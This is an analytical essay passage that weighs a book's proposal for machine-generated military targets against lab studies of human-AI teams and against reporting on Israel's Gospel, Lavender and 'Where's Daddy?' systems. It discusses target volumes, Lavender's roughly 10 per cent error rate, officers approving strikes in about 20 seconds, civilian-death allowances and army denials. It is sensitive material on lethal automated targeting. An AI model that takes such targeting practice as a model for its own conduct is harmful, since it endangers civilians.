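Human-machine teams may have more potential than current results suggest. Shoresh paired a program that imitates human players with a much stronger one and found that the pair could, in principle, gain a lot if the right partner were chosen for each position. But a trained network was better than an expert even at deciding when to trust the human-like program.

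Chess may also be too pessimistic a comparison. Unlike a chess program, a targets machine lacks some of the relevant information, so an officer who knows that a certain village holds weddings on Thursdays may have something to add for a long time.

### Teams in the laboratory

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. (Malone also wrote *Superminds*, one of two books that Y.S. says deeply influenced his own.) AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by people. The paper measures differences in standard deviations to compare very different tasks.

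On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also included a test of the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.35. The same three researchers found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, where teams beat people alone by 0.64 and fell short of the better partner by 0.23.

The 2024 analysis is a closer match for the targets machine because it covered mostly older kinds of AI, while the new one leaves out simple predictive models. Its most useful result for judging the proposal is that the team's performance depended on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better, the team did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. A person who overrules a better AI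 without knowing when it is wrong will replace more right answers than wrong ones.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in decision tasks, while teams made gains in creating content. Approving a target is a decision, so this finding counts against Y.S.'s proposal. The paper also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, although the new analysis suggests that the problem persists.

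These results don't show that an army should remove the officer whenever the machine scores better. The experiments mostly measure speed, accuracy or quality, and a simple accuracy score counts bombing a family and missing a launcher as equal mistakes. Y.S. wants people involved partly for their ethics, which such a score doesn't measure. The average is also a poor guide to any particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

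Some of those differences favour Y.S.'s proposal. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is how he wants analysts and machines to work. Participants recruited from online crowdwork sites benefited less than others, so trained analysts might gain more than average. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons are exploratory and don't establish causes.

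*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 370 experimental conditions behind the 2024 analysis and suggests that human–AI teams do better when people get both explanations from the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right. To provide that feedback, an army would have to inspect the places it had struck or regularly test its officers on old cases where it had since learned the truth.

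## What the use of such systems in war has shown

Israel has used machine learning to help find targets in Gaza since at least 2021, but nobody has published an independent audit of the systems. The public evidence is mostly anonymous officers' accounts, army statements and counts of targets struck. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools but could not establish when or where the army had used them. Yuval Abraham, the Israeli journalist behind the best-known reports, told Democracy Now! (2023) that his knowledge was partial and that military censors had vetted everything he published. He also shared his 2024 interviews with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024) and co-directed a 2026 film on the subject, so several seemingly independent accounts rely on his reporting.

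The systems resemble the one in the book, but this doesn't prove that the book led to them. The army set up its Targeting Directorate, a unit that uses AI to produce targets, in 2019, two years before the book came out. Y.S. may have influenced that work from the inside, or he may have described something already under way.

### How many targets

Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview (Ynet, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*) that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 11-day operation of May 2021, he said, the directorate's "machine" produced 100 new targets a day, and the army attacked half of them.

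Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase. Other figures are much lower. JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'* reports Kochavi saying in 2022 that the IDF now identified as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, and The Jerusalem Post puts the unit's improvement at tenfold, from about 10 targets in ten days to about 100. The figures may cover different fronts. Comparing a quiet year with a day of war also exaggerates the machine's effect, because fighters reveal their positions when they fire rockets. The directorate also has hundreds of officers and soldiers, so its output isn't due to software alone.

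Y.S. was right that finding targets by hand is slow. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, estimates that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. That is at most five per officer, slower than the rate that follows from the numbers in Y.S.'s book.

The army said that it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, Abraham's 2023 investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call, sets this beside the earlier operations in Gaza:

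| Operation in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

About 430 a day is less than a third of the 1,500 in the book, but Y.S. was counting new targets found, and the army was counting targets struck. The army may have found many more than it struck. Before the war, a senior officer said the army could now produce targets faster than it attacked them.

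The count also doesn't show how many targets came from AI. As a rough estimate for 2021, if the machine ran on all 11 days and the army attacked 50 of its targets each day, it supplied about 550 of the 1,500 targets struck, or a little over a third. There are no comparable figures for 2023.

The best evidence for Y.S.'s argument is that the army kept striking targets at a high rate. It struck 2,687 in the first five days, or 537 a day, and about 410 a day over the next 30. In 2014 and 2021, according to +972's sources, the air force ran out of targets of military value within a few weeks, even though it was striking at much lower rates. NZ Herald reports that the supply of targets ran low this time too, and that the army used an AI system called the Gospel to generate hundreds more.

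A list of targets can also grow because commanders accept more kinds of buildings as targets. Of the 2,687 targets in the first five days, 1,329 were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. +972's sources said the main purpose of hitting these was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The army said all these attacks had a legitimate military target.

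The pressure to strike more targets came from the top. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When Halevi said the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

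### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. +972's sources said that it processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could, and that its suggestions include the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The file on each home gives the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. One source said that if commanders set the limit at five, officers could act on every file that showed five or fewer.

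A person looks at each target before the attack but, according to a former intelligence officer, "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Someone who worked in the new directorate described preparing targets from a checklist and feeling that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". An officer who feels judged this way has little reason to act like Reish Lakish, the study partner who always found objections.

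The army's account is very different. In November 2023 it said that the Gospel improves accurate, high-quality intelligence, and a senior intelligence official said that the resulting strikes did great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to others. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. Defence sources told Ynet that the approval process had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of expected harm to civilians or the possible presence of hostages. If so, approval was more than a formality in those cases, but the rejection rate depends on how many targets were reviewed. For example, 300 rejections would be 30% of 1,000 targets but 2% of 15,000.

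### Lavender and the 20 seconds

According to Human Rights Watch, Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers decide how high a score makes someone a target. It apparently learns from people the army already suspects and looks for others like them. Such a system can be trained without any examples of confirmed civilians, and the book's method has the same gap.

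Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender and used Y.S.'s book for examples of what might raise a score, such as being in a chat group with a suspect. The organization's description is therefore not independent evidence that Lavender uses the signs in the book.

Abraham's 2024 investigation, whose opening appears on the website of Jews for Justice for Palestinians, draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who served in the war. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind a name. One spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that it was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour shifts.

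This check can catch only one kind of mistake, for example when a suspect has given his old phone to his sister. It cannot detect that the system has wrongly linked a man to Hamas.

The officers put the error rate at about 10 per cent. Ynet adds that the intelligence unit arrived at 90 per cent accuracy by checking a random sample of Lavender's predictions. This figure seems to be precision, the share of people marked by Lavender who were marked correctly. If so, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked were marked wrongly.

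Even that may be too favourable. +972 gives an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If 33,300 of the people marked were militants, Lavender must have found nearly every Hamas member plus at least 3,300 from Islamic Jihad. That is possible, but the estimate may also have been too low, or the people checking the sample may have defined membership broadly. A sample is also a poor guide to the error rate once officers lower the score required to make someone a target.

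The army rejects most of this in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It says that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people it may attack. It also says that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike.

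The denial about prediction is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch points to a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The statement about directives is more plausible, since an army can require careful checks that hurried officers skip. But this doesn't fully reconcile the two accounts, because Abraham's sources say the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Records of how long officers kept each file open might settle the matter, if the army has them and releases them.

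### The dispute in 2026

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary *NAZA* opened at the Venice Film Festival. The title is Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage. The National (2026) quotes a soldier in the film as saying "Twenty Naza became a benchmark", meaning that 20 civilian deaths were acceptable in an attack on a suspected Hamas operative. He also recalled approval for 500 deaths in a single attack. Another interviewee, who had helped develop Lavender, admitted having felt uncomfortable.

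Defence officials first responded in a Hebrew article, *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט* (Ben Kimon, 2026). They acknowledged that algorithms help to incriminate targets but said at least two people handle each one before an attack. An intelligence officer approves the target, and then a commander in the operations branch approves the strike. A senior military source called the figure of 500 baseless and said the permitted number of civilian deaths rises with the approver's seniority, but only to a few tens.

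The army replied formally on October 1. Ben Kimon (2026) lists the reply's seven points in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The army says that AI has "never independently selected targets", that no directive ever gave automatic permission to kill a fixed number of civilians, and that it has never approved a strike expected to kill close to 500 people. In i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), the army adds that the witnesses saw only the early stages of a long process and that their accounts lack dates, places and casualty figures.

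That is a fair objection to the claim about 500 deaths, which nobody can check without knowing which strike it was. It is weaker against the reports of hasty checks, because the people who said they rushed were describing their own work. "Never independently" is also a much narrower denial than the one in 2024, because it remains true even if an officer approves a machine's suggestion after 20 seconds. The army and its critics now seem to agree that algorithms help pick targets and that people approve them. They disagree about how closely those people check the targets, and a second approval adds little if the second person trusts the first.

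The army also says it assesses the results of its strikes, and that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. The book's proposal included no such step. Hundreds of reviews is a small number compared with 15,000 targets in the first 35 days alone, though the army may have assessed many more strikes than it reviewed.

In June 2026 the newspaper Haaretz obtained internal army documents about different equipment, which Kikar HaShabbat's *המסמכים נחשפים* (2026) summarises in Hebrew. Drones became a central "target generator" in Gaza and Lebanon, partly through an onboard computer called Server in the Sky. According to a passage of Haaretz's report quoted in The Canary (2026), the software detects and classifies targets and decides whether to keep tracking them or pass them on to commanders, pilots or troops. A separate set of cameras lets one drone film about 80 square kilometres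 at once, roughly a quarter of Gaza.

This comes closer than Lavender to two of Y.S.'s other aims, connecting intelligence to fire and tracking a target's current state. A drone can detect that people have just entered a building, but often cannot identify them. The army responded that AI is only an aid and that every strike requires an individual human assessment.

### Harm to civilians

Y.S. expected that knowing a target's context would reduce harm to civilians. In Gaza the army seems to have had much of this knowledge. One of +972's sources said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home."

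Abraham's sources described another tool, "Where's Daddy?", which told officers when a marked man had entered his family's house. The army usually attacked at night, with the family there, because the men were easier to find at home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool with this function. In the book's terms, such an alert tells an officer that the target is "manned". But the man's children sleep in the same house, so the information that helped the army find him also led it to strike when civilians were most at risk.

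The information could also be wrong. Human Rights Watch warns that phone location data is too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular place. On October 10, 2023, an air strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time.

According to +972's figures, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members by November 11, 2023, compared with 20 in the whole of the 2014 war. The army had struck between 2.4 and 2.8 times as many targets as in 2014, but over 15 times as many families had suffered such a loss. By this rough measure, the harm per target was five or six times greater.

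Software alone can't explain this. In a longer extract at Green Social Thought, Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, where it had previously allowed none. They said that on several occasions it allowed more than 100 for a senior commander. The army denies that there were fixed allowances, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that even Abraham's sources said civilian harm had to be estimated before a bombing. The air force also stopped firing small warning shots at roofs wherever it believed there was an enemy. Hamas had dug tunnels under homes and put fighters among civilians. The army attributes its changed rules to the emergency after October 7, when it faced rocket fire, a breached border and the threat of a second front in the north.

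These policies probably mattered more than the software, but their effect depended on it. Permission to kill 15 civilians along with a junior fighter has a far greater effect when a machine supplies the names and addresses of thousands of such fighters than when the army can find only a few.

Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. It does not separate fighters from civilians, and the civilian share is in dispute. The Guardian and +972 calculated a share of 83 per cent by comparing the 8,900 dead fighters the army had identified with the total of 53,000 deaths at the time. The Algemeiner's *ITV's 'Breaking Ranks'* objects that this counts everyone else as a civilian. The objection is valid, since some of the dead whom the army had not identified were surely fighters, but the share could be well below 83 per cent and still be a majority.

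### Whether the wars were shorter

The main fighting in Gaza lasted two years, until the ceasefire of October 2025. Two weeks into the bombing, the Israeli commentator Avi Issacharoff wrote that Hamas's military arm did not seem to have suffered significant harm. The large supply of targets may have made the war longer, because an air force that runs out of targets has a reason to stop, and the Gospel removed that reason. The war's length doesn't show that this happened, since there were many reasons for it, including the hostages, the tunnels and Israel's aim of eliminating Hamas altogether.

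Lebanon is a better test because it is the war Y.S. was writing about. Israel's 2024 campaign began with sabotage. According to the London Review of Books, thousands of Hezbollah pagers exploded on September 17, killing 12 people and injuring more than 2,000, and exploding walkie-talkies killed at least 25 the next day. On September 23 the army said it had struck about 1,600 targets, and Lebanon's health ministry reported more than 500 deaths. The number of targets is close to the book's 1,500, but many of them presumably came from lists the army had built up over years, so the strikes don't show that a machine could find that many new ones every day.

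A ceasefire followed on November 27, after about nine weeks, roughly twice the length of the 2006 war. Hezbollah fared much worse than it had then, and it stopped firing while the war in Gaza continued, which it had said it would not do. This is probably the best support the theory of victory has received. But Israel had also crippled Hezbollah's communications, killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and sent in ground troops, and nobody can say how much the daily supply of targets added. Fighting later resumed, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* refers to a new ceasefire in April 2026.

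### The legal argument

The laws of war require an army to distinguish military targets from civilians, to take all feasible precautions, and to refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch does not class Lavender and the Gospel as autonomous weapons, because a person decides on each attack. But it objects that the law presumes people to be civilians, whereas Lavender marks them as suspects for behaviour that may be innocent. It argues that officers broke the law if they acted on Lavender's output without enough scrutiny and civilians died.

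Ben Daniel objects that the law assesses attacks one at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the combined result of thousands of them. If commanders accept 15 civilian deaths for each of 1,000 junior fighters, every strike has its own file and approval, but no one ever has to decide whether killing all 1,000 fighters is worth the lives of 15,000 civilians.

The Cipher Brief defends the army by arguing that a strike's legality depends only on whether the commander made a reasonable judgment in the circumstances at the time. No manual sets an acceptable number of civilian deaths, and the value of killing a particular enemy depends on what that person does. On this view, a high civilian death toll can't show that any one strike was unlawful. Defenders add that software can make each strike safer. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post, gives the example of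 a building with a neighbour on one side and open ground on the other, where choosing the right direction of attack could spare the people next door. This is a real benefit, but it comes after somebody has chosen the building, and it doesn't protect the residents if that choice was wrong.

The standard of reasonableness may help the critics more than the defenders expect, because what is reasonable depends on what the army knows. An officer with a single file sees a target that is 90 per cent likely to be correct, but an army that approves 1,000 such files knows that about 100 are wrong, although it doesn't know which. That is a strong reason to check every file more carefully, and RUSI argues that analysts and commanders must also understand how the machine produced its result. Nine officers working eight-hour shifts could have spent ten minutes on each of the 430 targets the army struck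 on an average day, which weakens any reply that there was no time for this in the first weeks of the war.
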